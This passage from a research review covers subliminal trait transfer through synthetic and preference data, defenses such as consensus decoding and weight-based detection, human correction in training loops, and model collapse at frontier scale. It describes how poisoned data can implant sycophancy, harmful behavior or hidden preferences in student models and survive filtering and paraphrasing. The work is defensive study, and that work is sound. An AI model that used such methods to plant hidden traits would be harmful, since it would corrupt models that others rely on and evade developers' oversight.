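The strongest evidence against relying on unrelated models comes from data that a model selected but did not write. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) applies a method called logit-linear selection to preference data, which consist of pairs of responses with one marked as better. A model scores each pair by how much an instruction describing a trait would raise the model's preference for the better response, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs. Training a student model on these pairs can produce the trait even though none of them mentions it. In one case, a student learned to answer in Spanish from data that contained no Spanish.

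The method adds up many weak tendencies. Suppose each pair pushes a model toward or away from a trait by a random amount that averages 0.02 toward it, with a standard deviation of 1. About 51% of the pairs then point toward the trait, so a person or judge who reads them one at a time will notice nothing. But over 25,000 pairs the average pushes add up to 500, while the standard deviation of the total is only about 158. Syla and Li (2026), in notes from a lecture on *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain transfer between model families by assuming that different models represent prompts and responses in similar ways, so the same pairs push them all in roughly the same direction.

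Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tested this with more serious traits. They used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to select 25,000 pairs from about 740,000, once for sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users) and once for harmful behavior. They then trained that model and four unrelated ones on each set. Each trait became stronger than in models trained on random pairs. Because the researchers picked only the most extreme 3% of the pairs, an ordinary pipeline should produce a much weaker effect. Still, the result shows that using an unrelated base model does not guarantee protection against a deliberate attack.

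Using a different teacher or base model addresses traits that a reader can't see in the data. If a teacher flatters users, writes everything as lists or gets a date wrong, this shows up in the training text, and any student can learn it by ordinary imitation, whatever its base model. An outside teacher also has visible habits of its own, so the developer still needs verifiers and filters to catch them.

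### Judges as teachers

A model can pass on a trait without writing any training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a judge model chose between a student model's own answers, and training on those choices shifted the student's preference toward the judge's favorite animal. In some cases, the effect grew from the first round of training to the second.

In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the students received only scores. The students, small Llama and Qwen models, wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored them. Reinforcement learning then made the students more likely to write lists like the high-scoring ones. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of each student with a judge that preferred a different animal. Two of the 48 versions of the experiment failed a basic check. In 17 of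 the remaining 46, the student's preference reliably moved toward its judge's animal.

The shifts were small. For example, a transfer score of 0.035 means that the relative likelihood of the two animal names differed by about 7% between the two students. In several of the 17 cases, the students' answers did not measurably change. But when the judges favored rude, harsh or persuasive writing instead of an animal, some students' answers did show that preference.

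Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. The judge's preference still showed in its scores, and the judge still changed the student, but it favored different lists, which did not shift the student's preference for the animal. This supports using a judge from another family, which also reduces judges' occasional favoritism toward related models. The support is limited because transfer also disappeared with some judges from the student's own family that had learned the same preference from different data. Kim and Choi also caution that failing to detect an effect doesn't show that it is absent.

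### Several teachers

A developer who can't be sure of any one teacher can use several. Mixing their data reduces each teacher's share, and unrelated signals may interfere with one another. Chauhan and Shah (2026) found in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* that signals from several teachers canceled out in small image classifiers, although each carried a similar amount of information on its own. But mixing has no mechanism for rejecting a trait, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that adding clean data sometimes strengthened a hidden behavior that had little effect before.

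Consensus decoding uses several teachers to block traits that they don't share. At each step, every teacher assigns a probability to each possible next token. The simplest version of the method takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives each token, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If one teacher is biased towards pandas and another towards eagles, this rule uses the second teacher's lower probability for "panda" and the first teacher's lower probability for "eagle".

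| Next word | Panda teacher | Eagle teacher | Average | Lowest, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 40% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| panda | 55% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| eagle | 5% | 55% | 30% | 10% |

Averaging leaves a 60% chance of one of the two unwanted answers, while the consensus rule cuts it to 20%.

*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to clean fine-tuning data from several sources. The researchers trained a separate teacher on each source's data, generated new responses by consensus, and trained a fresh student on those responses. In one test, two sources taught the model to end its answers with a joke, and each also contained number lists with a hidden preference, one for pandas and one for eagles. This test used a variant of the rule that uses the base model's probability when the teachers disagree about how to change it. The student ended 86%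 of its answers with a joke, and its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the base model's. Pooling the data or averaging the teachers' weights kept more of the unwanted preferences.

In a more practical test, all four teachers learned a useful skill, recognizing what a user's request is for, and between one and three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The students recognized 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model. They gave bad medical answers only 2.5% to 5% of the time, even when three of the four teachers had learned to give them.

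That protection depends on requiring all the teachers to agree, which can also remove a useful skill if one source lacks it. When only three of four sources taught the joke, the unanimous rule produced no jokes in 128 responses, while a rule requiring three teachers to agree produced 104. But the three-teacher rule let more harm through in the medical test. It gave 1, 13 and 36 bad answers out of 80 with one, two and three harmful teachers, respectively.

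Narang and colleagues assume that more sources teach the useful behavior than teach any single unwanted one. In practice, majority agreement works only if a minority of sources carry the trait. The assumption fails if supposedly independent sources used the same teacher. Three vendors may sell different datasets that were all written by one model, and the consensus will then preserve that model's hidden trait as if it were a shared skill. A developer has to check which model wrote each dataset as well as which company sold it. Consensus also can't remove a trait that the base model already has.

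### Searching the data for a trait

A developer who already has a large dataset from a teacher of unknown ancestry can look for the few tokens that carry most of the signal. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), the five most revealing tokens in a response accounted for about 70% of the measured difference between a teacher with the trait and one without it. Simon Schrodi and colleagues had already found that ignoring the positions where differently biased teachers choose different tokens weakens the transfer.

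*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tests data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behavior, against filtering the tokens on which teachers differ. Filtering as few as 10% of the examples by attribution removed much of the effect in some cases but not others. Token filtering worked best for most animals and models. However, it requires comparison teachers with other versions of the trait, which a developer can't build without knowing the trait.

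Two newer methods don't require knowing which trait to look for. Hu and colleagues look for the instruction that would make a model most likely to produce the dataset. They first find a string of numbers that works as an instruction, then have the model put it into words, keeping the sentences that fit the data best. On number lists from teachers that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 recovered instructions named the right animal. One instruction recovered from the cat data began by describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The method also recovered sycophantic and harmful instructions from the selected preference data in at least one of three attempts for almost all of the models. It almost never recovered them from random preference data. Its output can contain invented details, and Hu and colleagues tested it only on datasets built to have hidden effects.

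Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look at the student's weights instead. They have one teacher write several datasets for different tasks, fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each, and compare how the weights change. A hidden trait should appear in every copy to about the same degree, while useful skills vary with the task. The estimated trait direction is

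û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S describes how the changes vary between datasets. Suppose the trait contributes 1 unit on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a skill contributes 5 units with a standard deviation of 3. If the two vary independently, dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, so the trait stands out although it is the smaller change.

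The developer can then exaggerate the change in that direction to see what the trait is, and subtract it from the student. Egan and colleagues identified and suppressed animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with almost no loss in task performance. However, the method always returns some direction, and the most consistent one might be a harmless formatting habit. The method also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher.

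Paraphrasing the data with an unrelated model is simpler and replaces many of the teacher's word choices. But it can't be applied to number lists without changing their content, and the paraphrasing model becomes a second teacher with its own traits. Paraphrasing also isn't dependable against an attacker. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that deliberately planted traits transferred between model families and survived 11 defenses applied to the data, including paraphrasing every example.

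Whatever the method, developers still need to test the student for more than the teacher's known traits. In Zhao and Zhong's *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that preferred emerald could make a student favor green more than emerald. In 75% of 900 comparisons, some other trait in the same category gained more than the teacher's own. A clean result also applies only to the student tested. Hu and colleagues recovered hidden preferences from data that had barely affected two Llama students, and small changes to the training method then made those students acquire the preferences.

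### The cost of an unrelated teacher

A teacher unrelated to the student may be less effective. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on about 5 million tokens of text that various models had written without any prompt. The student's own text helped it most, followed by text from a larger Qwen2.5 model. Text from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model with different training, helped less, and text from a small Llama model often made the student worse. A Llama student did no better with Qwen's text than with its own on the tests where it improved at all. The models most closely related to the student, which carry the highest risk of hidden transfer, were therefore the most useful sources.

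This training data was unusual, since developers normally give a teacher tasks and source documents. When trained on answers to real requests, Schaffelder and Gatt's small Llama student did better with outside teachers than with an earlier version of itself as the teacher. Any loss in performance from using an outside teacher probably varies by task, and developers can measure it by training small students on equal amounts of data from each candidate teacher.

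Legal restrictions may also limit the choice of teachers. Commercial providers commonly forbid customers to use a model's output to develop competing models, and licenses for open models can impose other conditions. The only strong teacher a company can freely use may be its own previous model, which is likely to be closely related to the student.

Consensus decoding also takes more compute, because every teacher must run for each token of the new training data, although the finished student runs alone. Differences in style can also hide agreement between sources. In a test by Narang and colleagues, one source introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", and the basic consensus rule kept the joke in only 5 of 128 responses. Matching phrases by meaning raised this to 111, but the researchers had chosen two labels that were easy to match, and real datasets differ in many more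 ways.

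## Human correction inside training loops

Choosing a different teacher can stop a hidden trait from passing to the student, but it doesn't help when every available teacher gets the same question wrong. The right answer then has to come from outside the models, often from a person. People can reject a bad output, repair it, or write a new answer when it isn't worth repairing.

### What a repair adds

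Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, treat rejection as changing the proportions of what a model already writes. If the model never writes the right answer, the probability of that answer stays at zero, however good the reviewer is.

Suppose a model dates a treaty to 1987 in 60% of its answers and to 1985 in the rest, but the true year is 1978. If a reviewer rejects every answer, the next model gets no data about the treaty, whereas changing the year to 1978 supplies the missing fact and keeps the rest of the text. Accepting or rejecting an answer provides at most one bit of information, while picking one year out of 100 plausible ones provides up to 6.6 bits.

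### Moving samples toward the truth

Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, represent repair by a correction function, which moves generated samples toward the true distribution before the next round of training. In their theory, the corrected distribution is

p(corrected) = [p(model) + γ · p(best)] / (1 + γ),

where p(best) is the closest that this type of model can come to the truth, and γ is the strength of the correction. If a rare disease should appear in 1% of texts and the model mentions it in 0.2%, a strength of 1 raises its share to 0.6%, and a strength of 3 raises it to 0.8%.

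Each round fine-tunes the latest model on all the original real data plus λ corrected samples per real one. In the simplest case, where the model can represent the truth exactly, a round multiplies the bound on the remaining initial error by

λ / [(1 − λ)(1 + γ)].

With 0.4 synthetic samples per real one, this factor is 0.67 without correction and 0.33 with correction at a strength of 1. After five rounds, 13% of the initial error could remain without correction and 0.4% with it. Each round also adds new error from limited data and imperfect training, which accumulates to about 3 times the amount added in one round without correction and 1.5 times with it.

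The theorem requires the first model to be close to the best one. It also requires less than half as much synthetic data as real data without correction, and less than an equal amount with perfect correction. The second limit is probably an artifact of the proof, since perfectly corrected samples come from the best possible model and more of them should do no harm. Gillman and colleagues conjecture that correction allows more synthetic data than the theorem permits.

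Nobody has access to p(best), so the main experiment used a physics simulator in place of an expert. A diffusion model turned descriptions such as "get down on all fours and crawl across the floor" into sequences of body poses. Some generated bodies floated or put a foot through the floor. A controller inside the simulator imitated each sequence as closely as the laws of physics allowed, and this imitation replaced the original in the training data.

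The researchers ran the loop for 50 generations. With only 64 real movements and as many synthetic ones, the uncorrected model's movements drifted away from real ones and did not get better at matching their descriptions. With correction, quality was more stable and eventually came close to that of a model trained on the real movements alone. Correction therefore made the synthetic data safe, but this comparison doesn't show that adding the data helped. With 2,794 real movements and a quarter as many synthetic ones, the uncorrected model degraded less, though its quality was still worse and more erratic.

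A corrector can also make the data less varied. The team excluded movements involving chairs because the simulator couldn't handle objects. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, they replaced each generated image with the nearest of 16 average shapes for that digit. The digits stayed legible for 50 rounds, but the corrected data contained at most 160 different images, so unusual handwriting could remain only in the real data.

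### Outside answers for the hardest prompts

A developer who can't have people correct everything can send them only the prompts on which the model fails. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method based on boosting, a technique that trains weak classifiers in sequence, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

In each round, the model makes k attempts at every prompt, and an exact check keeps a correct answer if there is one. Prompts with no correct attempt go to an outside labeler, who might be a person writing new answers or repairing the model's. At least a share β of the labeler's answers must be correct, but nobody has to know which ones. The next model trains on the checked answers and all the labeler's answers, right or wrong. Training on a correct answer from the labeler gives the model some chance of producing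 it later, when the check can find it and add it to the data again.

If the labeler is right 10% of the time, the set of failed prompts shrinks by at least 10% per round, so less than a tenth of it remains after 22 rounds. The theorem guarantees an error of at most ε on the training prompts, with high probability, after

T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds, where α is the total weight of the labeler's answers in each round. For 7,000 prompts, a target of 95% accuracy, β of 0.1 and α of 0.05, 58 rounds are enough if the model makes 170 attempts per prompt in each. Such a small weight works only because the theorem assumes a learner that reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, however rare an example is.

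The most demanding assumption is that the labeler stays right 10% of the time as the remaining prompts get harder. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already answered the easy prompts would do much worse on the rest. They reply that the model also improves, so people can increasingly correct answers that are nearly right instead of writing them from scratch.

The experiments tested the method on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and MBPP (short Python tasks). The table shows accuracy on new problems after five rounds.

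| Training data | Math | Python |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| All of the model's answers | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Correct answers only | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Correct answers, plus outside answers to random problems | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| Correct answers, plus outside answers to failed problems | 44.6% | 32.8% |

In math, adding outside answers at all accounted for most of the gain over filtering, and directing them to failed problems added 2.6 points. In Python, directing them this way helped on the training problems but not on new ones, possibly because there were only 374 training problems.

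The experiment used no human labelers. The "outside" answers came from the original Gemma model, which had a fixed number of attempts to divide among the problems it received. The researchers then used the answer check to select from its output. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of making more attempts at hard problems, but it doesn't measure what human knowledge adds.

*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) studies which examples are best to train on for simple linear classifiers, where hard examples are those near the boundary between two classes. When labels are clean and examples far outnumber input features, training works best on only the hardest examples, twice as many as there are features. With 40 features, that means keeping 80 examples out of thousands. A hundredfold increase in the original data then cuts the error to about a hundredth, compared with a tenth when training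 on everything. Easy examples can be better when data are scarce or when a flawed model supplies the labels. A model with a slightly misplaced boundary mislabels mainly the examples near it, so human labels are most likely to correct errors there.

### A simulated loop in medical records

Hospitals could create this kind of loop if models draft clinical notes and later models train on the resulting records. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) simulated this with real records and images in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. The first model trained on real data. Each of the four later generations started again from the same pretrained model and trained only on the previous generation's output.

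In a test with 216,307 chest X-ray reports, the vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports. Using real X-rays as input didn't prevent the damage in another model. The share of its reports that stated "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The results for collapsed lung are inconsistent. Detection fell to 30% in one analysis, but in another the model reported the condition in 95% of all images. In generated X-rays, the share that appeared to show men rose from 53% to about 70%.

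Two physicians then edited 100 discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable, without knowing which model generation had produced each one. They changed 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65.4% from the next generation, and an average of 87.6% from the last two generations.

He and colleagues did not put the edited summaries back into training, so these figures measure how much work correction takes, not how it affects the loop. They tested three other safeguards: mixing in real data, generating more synthetic data, and filtering. The filter kept the synthetic reports most similar to real ones and favored unusual real reports. The next table gives results for a small GPT-2 model after four generations. The model's perplexity on real reports started at about 5.4.

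| Training data | Perplexity on real reports | Different words in output |
|---|---|---|
| All synthetic | 211.5 | 62 |
| All synthetic, growing to five times the amount | 346.6 | 84 |
| 25% real | 8.19 | 43 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.09 | 93 |
| 50% real | 6.81 | not given |
| 75% real | 6.21 | not given |

Real data prevented most of the rise in perplexity, but a 25% share did not make the output more varied. Filtering doubled the vocabulary, but only to 93 words, compared with 6,025 at the start. For X-ray images, filtering with 25% real data worked almost as well as 50% real data without filtering. Adding more synthetic images improved quality only slightly and did not correct the shift toward male patients.

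### What human work costs

Experiments that vary the share of expert-corrected examples in a training loop are hard to find. The closest ones vary the share of data that people wrote or labeled. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024), replacing 125 of 5,000 synthetic examples with human ones reliably improved models for checking facts and answering questions.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compare human and synthetic data at equal cost. They estimate that a human choice between two responses costs $1.30, while generating and labeling a synthetic pair costs 1 to 2 cents. At those prices, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or, for general requests, about 98,000 synthetic ones. Synthetic data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then leveled off. For general requests, human data became competitive only at $13,000, where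 it beat the best synthetic result for two of three models. For summaries, it never matched synthetic data. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources generally did no better than the best single source.

These results suggest that untargeted human labeling is poor value, but they are weaker evidence about expert correction, because the people in this study chose between responses instead of correcting them, and a language model judged the results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar division of labor, in which synthetic data dominate where models are more reliable than people, but people remain essential for establishing what is true and at the limits of what models can do.

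Correcting a response takes an expert longer than choosing between two. *For the record*, a review of automatic note-taking in health care, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. Correcting 1,000 notes at that speed would take 75 hours. But in one study the review cites, human editing cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

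### Errors that reviewers accept or cannot see

People often accept wrong answers they would not have given themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The figures therefore don't predict error rates in ordinary practice, but they show that expertise alone isn't enough protection. People defer more when an output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, and developers often need experts most for such outputs.

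An expert could answer the question before seeing the model's draft. The draft then can't influence that answer, but it also saves much less time.

Experts also disagree. When two researchers on Banerjee's team compared 50 pairs of responses for each task, they made the same choice 80% of the time for general requests but only 60% of the time for summaries. Random choices would agree about half the time. Asking several experts about each output exposes these disagreements but multiplies the cost. Relying on one expert is also risky, because Yi and colleagues showed that repeated accept-or-reject decisions pull a model toward the verifier's beliefs, and repeated repairs by one person could do the same.

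Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. Someone also has to compare the whole dataset with real records, since some omissions can't be seen in any single text. For example, a thousand X-ray reports may each be accurate even though none describes a fracture. Reviewers also can't correct a trait hidden in a list of numbers by reading it.

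### Choosing which outputs to review

Developers already direct people to the outputs most likely to need work. For *HiFi-UMI* (2026), a robotics dataset, reviewers concentrate on examples that automatic checks flagged or that an AI system labeled with low confidence. They adjust labels, add missing details or mark examples for removal, and the system records each correction. For *SAM 3* (2025), a model that outlines objects in images, AI verifiers screen the outputs and people correct the failures. This more than doubled the team's labeling speed.

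In a hypothetical example, a developer has 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong, and $5,000 to spend on reviews at $5 each. Reviewers can check 1,000 outputs and fix every error they see.

| Outputs reviewed | Errors fixed | Errors left | Cost per error fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 900 | $50 |
| Least certain, if 40% of them are wrong | 400 | 600 | $12.50 |
| Least certain, if 5% of them are wrong | 50 | 950 | $100 |

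Reviewing the least certain outputs fixes four times as many errors as random review if the model's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors. Uncertain outputs may take longer to check. If each took twice as long, the same budget would fix about 200 errors, still twice as many as random review. In the last row, where the model is confidently wrong, random review works better.

Repeated training can turn the second case into the third. Song and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned code models on 5,000 of their own programs per round. When a model judged its own programs, its acceptance scores rose while its results on coding tests fell. Fixed outside checks, such as whether the code compiled, kept more programs usable, but every version of the loop ended below its starting point. In the medical simulation, the GPT-2 model trained only on synthetic reports had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own output.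 It predicted its own words with near certainty, so a reviewer could hardly use its uncertainty as a guide.

A developer can guard against this by using signals from outside the model, such as failed tests or disagreement between unrelated models, to select outputs for review, and by always reviewing some outputs at random. In the example, spending 900 reviews on the least certain outputs and 100 on a random sample of the others would fix about 367 errors instead of 400. About 40% of the uncertain outputs would be wrong, compared with 7% of the random ones. If the two rates converged in later rounds, the model's uncertainty would no longer help reviewers find errors.

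## Whether model collapse threatens frontier training

Most experiments on model collapse used small models, and many discarded the human data. Leading developers train on far more text, keep their old data and filter what they add. For them, the practical question is whether a new model trained partly on AI text is worse than the one they could have trained without it, using the same compute. The answer may differ for average test error, recall of rare facts, variety of output and the benefit of additional data. It may also differ between AI text that developers add on purpose, usually after testing it, and AI text that a web crawl picks up.

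### The case that the threat is overstated

Schaeffer and colleagues, who identified the eight definitions of collapse, also asked how closely each study resembles the training of leading models. They consider five conditions realistic:

- Developers use more compute for each new model.
- Training sets grow. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1, 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3.
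- Data quality rises, because developers filter better and newer models write better text.
- Synthetic text accumulates alongside old and new human text.
- The real share of all available data falls, though perhaps not to zero.

The studies with the most alarming results usually discarded all earlier data, kept the dataset at a fixed size and did not filter the model's output. Schaeffer and colleagues gave these studies less weight and judged each group of definitions of collapse separately. They expect that average error on real data will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit. Scaling laws may change, but nobody knows how. Although Schaeffer and colleagues mostly argue against alarm, they still expect that some rare cases and whole clusters of real data "will be lost", and say it is unclear how many or how quickly.

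The paper's weighting is a matter of judgment. Three of its four authors also helped write *Collapse or Thrive?*, one of the main studies in favor of accumulation. The paper acknowledges that others may find its conditions inaccurate or likely to change. A cautious reader could also argue that preventing a flood of poor synthetic text is easier than repairing the damage later.

Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long total collapse would take. In the simplest model, each generation is a random sample of the previous one, and the expected time until only one output remains is proportional to the size of the dataset. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing that collapse had begun.

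That estimate does not rule out losing rare facts, because a fact's survival depends on how many documents contain it, not on the size of the dataset. If the old data is not kept, a fact found in one document has an 84% chance of vanishing within ten generations. The chance is 18% for a fact in ten documents and negligible for a fact in 100. Keeping the human data prevents this permanent loss.

### What developers disclose

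Recent technical reports support several of the five conditions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, each more than twice as many as Llama 3 was trained on. DeepSeek removes "batched auto-generated and templated content" from its web data, citing the risk of model collapse.

Other developers also describe deliberately using large amounts of synthetic data, including Nvidia in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the American company Arcee in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), and the Korean company Upstage in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, gives less detail. The table also includes Kimi K2, the Moonshot model whose rewriting experiments were described earlier.

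| Model | Training tokens | Synthetic data disclosed | How developers made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | At most two rewrites of each large factual collection | Rewriting of factual and mathematical text |
| Solar Open | 19.7 trillion | 4.5 trillion tokens, reaching 64% of the data in later phases | Upstage's Solar Pro 2 and other open models |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion, from a mix of 20 trillion | Over 8 trillion tokens | Mostly rewriting of web pages |
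| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20 trillion | Filtered and synthetic web text together make up 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second | Rewriting of web pages, plus questions and legal exercises, many from Qwen3 models |
| GPT-6 Astra | Over 10 trillion | Amount not stated | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus specialized internal and outside models |

OpenAI trains new models on the output of their immediate predecessors, so the loop that collapse researchers study exists at the frontier. But it differs from the loop in the OPT-125M experiment because OpenAI also used web pages it collected between 2013 and 2026 and commissioned new examples from experienced professionals. GPT-6 Astra is also not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so the errors of earlier models can reach it only through the data.

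Even a developer who keeps all its data trains on only part of it. DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 3% of the estimated quadrillion. Training on a selection resembles the fixed-budget procedure that Kazdan and colleagues tested, in which models degraded slowly. Unlike in that procedure, developers choose text by quality and keep increasing the budget. Kazdan and colleagues conclude that collapse is unlikely to constrain future models because nobody will delete human data from the internet en masse.

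Disclosure has limits. Maynard explains that the EU template requires providers to tick a broad size band and state whether they used synthetic data, but not to give proportions. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here!* assessed 39 of these summaries and counted 20 others still missing. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that in California, OpenAI and Anthropic listed synthetic data only as a general category.

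None of these documents reports how much AI-generated text the web crawl included. DeepSeek's model card, for instance, describes the pretraining data as primarily public and licensed, but public web text can contain any amount of AI-generated text.

### Rising capabilities and the missing comparison

Models kept improving through 2026 while AI text spread across the web and developers generated trillions more tokens. Nvidia reports that the pretrained version of Nemotron 3 Ultra is significantly more accurate than several earlier open models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek v3.2. This continued improvement is strong evidence against a collapse severe enough to cancel out other progress.

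Improvement in newer models is weak evidence that AI text does no harm, because better algorithms and more compute can hide a loss. Suppose these would have cut a model's error from 10 to 8, but AI text in the web crawl added 0.5. The developer would see the error fall from 10 to 8.5 and have no reason to suspect a problem. To detect the harm, they would have to train a second model without the AI text and compare the two.

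None of the developers' reports above includes that comparison for a full training run. Nvidia's tests come closest. Its engineers took partly trained models, continued training for 100 billion tokens, and measured the effect of adding particular synthetic datasets. Questions generated from Wikipedia articles raised accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA from 40.2% to 50.2%. Legal datasets raised the average score on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, from 64.6 to 74.7.

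These results show that well-chosen synthetic data can improve the skills it targets. They provide little evidence about its effect on other knowledge, or about AI text that gets into training data by accident. Some of the gains may also come from familiarity with a type of question. Nvidia generated one dataset from the training portions of public benchmarks, leaving out the test portions. Training on it raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 30.8% to 41.9%, while average math accuracy hardly changed, from 87.6% to 87.9%.

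A full comparison would be expensive, and researchers would have to decide what to replace the AI text with. If a third of the English pages in a recent crawl are AI-written, a developer who removes them must repeat human pages, add older or lower-quality ones, or train on less data. Each option has drawbacks, so a model trained without the AI text might be worse overall even if that text did some harm.

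Running the comparison on smaller models would be affordable but might not reveal the damage that matters most. A model with 1 billion parameters may never learn a fact that appears on ten web pages, so removing five of them would not change its score. A much larger model might learn the fact from ten pages but not from five.

### Rare knowledge and slower returns

The main concern about frontier models is therefore gradual loss. A model's scores on benchmarks of common school and professional subjects could keep rising while it forgot local history, minor dialects or old software. In *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), Jarvis, Klein and colleagues argue that the cultural harm comes in the intermediate generations, when models still write well enough to influence people. Much of the loss would happen before their output became incomprehensible.

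Developers take steps against model collapse. DeepSeek built a larger multilingual corpus for V4, partly to capture rare knowledge from different cultures. The Kimi K2 team limited and checked its rewrites, but it describes synthetic data as an open area of research, with unsolved problems that include factual accuracy across varied sources, hallucinations and unintended toxicity. Neither team's report measures whether rare knowledge survived.

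Synthetic data could also reduce what developers gain from each additional token. Jarvis and colleagues illustrate this with the linear regression result from *Strong Model Collapse*. With clean data, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 requires increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 10,000. They estimate that it requires 100,000 if 10% of the examples are synthetic. In the earlier worked example with the same synthetic share, even 100,000 would not be quite enough, because 0.01 is the error floor.

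Jarvis and colleagues accept that this model may be pessimistic, and the experiments on pretraining mixtures showed the opposite effect for good rewrites. Careless text in a crawl therefore seems more likely to slow returns than rewrites that a developer has tested are, but nobody has measured the two separately at frontier scale.

### Low-resource languages and smaller developers

Jarvis and colleagues mainly argue that collapse will affect some communities long before others. Schaeffer and colleagues' estimate of trillions of models assumes abundant data, which many languages don't have. A language with little text online is already in the tails of a multilingual dataset. Its speakers may also lack the money to collect more human writing or train their own models.

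Cheap AI text could make contamination worse for languages with little human text. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that the amount of AI text in a language may come to depend on how many people speak it, while the amount of human text depends more on wealth. For example, if two languages with the same number of speakers each gain 10 billion words of AI text, the AI share is 10% in a language with 90 billion words of human text and 67% in one with 5 billion. Speakers of the second language contaminate their own data if they publish synthetic text, but if they publish nothing, their language becomes an even smaller part of the training mixture.

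There is little direct evidence on whether model collapse threatens frontier training. Jarvis and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-2, an older and mostly English model, assigns to sentences in several languages that use the Latin alphabet. After they added 5,000 generated samples per language, the probability distributions shifted upward and began to overlap, with Swedish and Polish changing most. But models usually assign high probability to their own output, so some shift was likely in any language. The measurement also doesn't show that a newly trained model would be worse at Swedish or Polish. Jarvis and colleagues call the result preliminary.

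Current estimates of AI text on the web don't show the predicted pattern either. Visokay and colleagues' estimate is about twice as high for English-only pages as for non-English ones. But the share could be much higher in some small languages, and their detector hasn't been tested on many of them.

For now, some developers use synthetic text to improve their models in these languages. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia translated English web documents into 12 priority languages for its work on Indic languages, those of the Indian subcontinent. A quality check accepts each translation or sends it for rewriting, and people review a sample. Nvidia then continued training its Super model on 100 billion tokens, 10% of which were a mixture of synthetic and natural Indic text. In tests with the Lightning model, a 10% share gave substantial gains, and larger shares added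 progressively less.

Translating English pages gives a model more practice in the target language but keeps the subjects of the originals. A model could learn to write the language fluently while knowing little about what its speakers discuss. Natural text in the mixture therefore matters even when synthetic text produces most of the gain in test scores.

Smaller developers also depend heavily on other companies' data. *KORMo* (2025) describes a Korean–English model trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens. A trillion of these were synthetic English web text that Nvidia generated with a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Only 36.3 billion were Korean web text, selected from an original 837 billion. A small developer benefits from Nvidia's filtering of English, but when selection leaves only about 4% of the available Korean text, a filter that misjudges an unusual style could remove most examples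 of it. A small team is also less likely to be able to afford a second training run to check whether this happened.

### Contamination among developers

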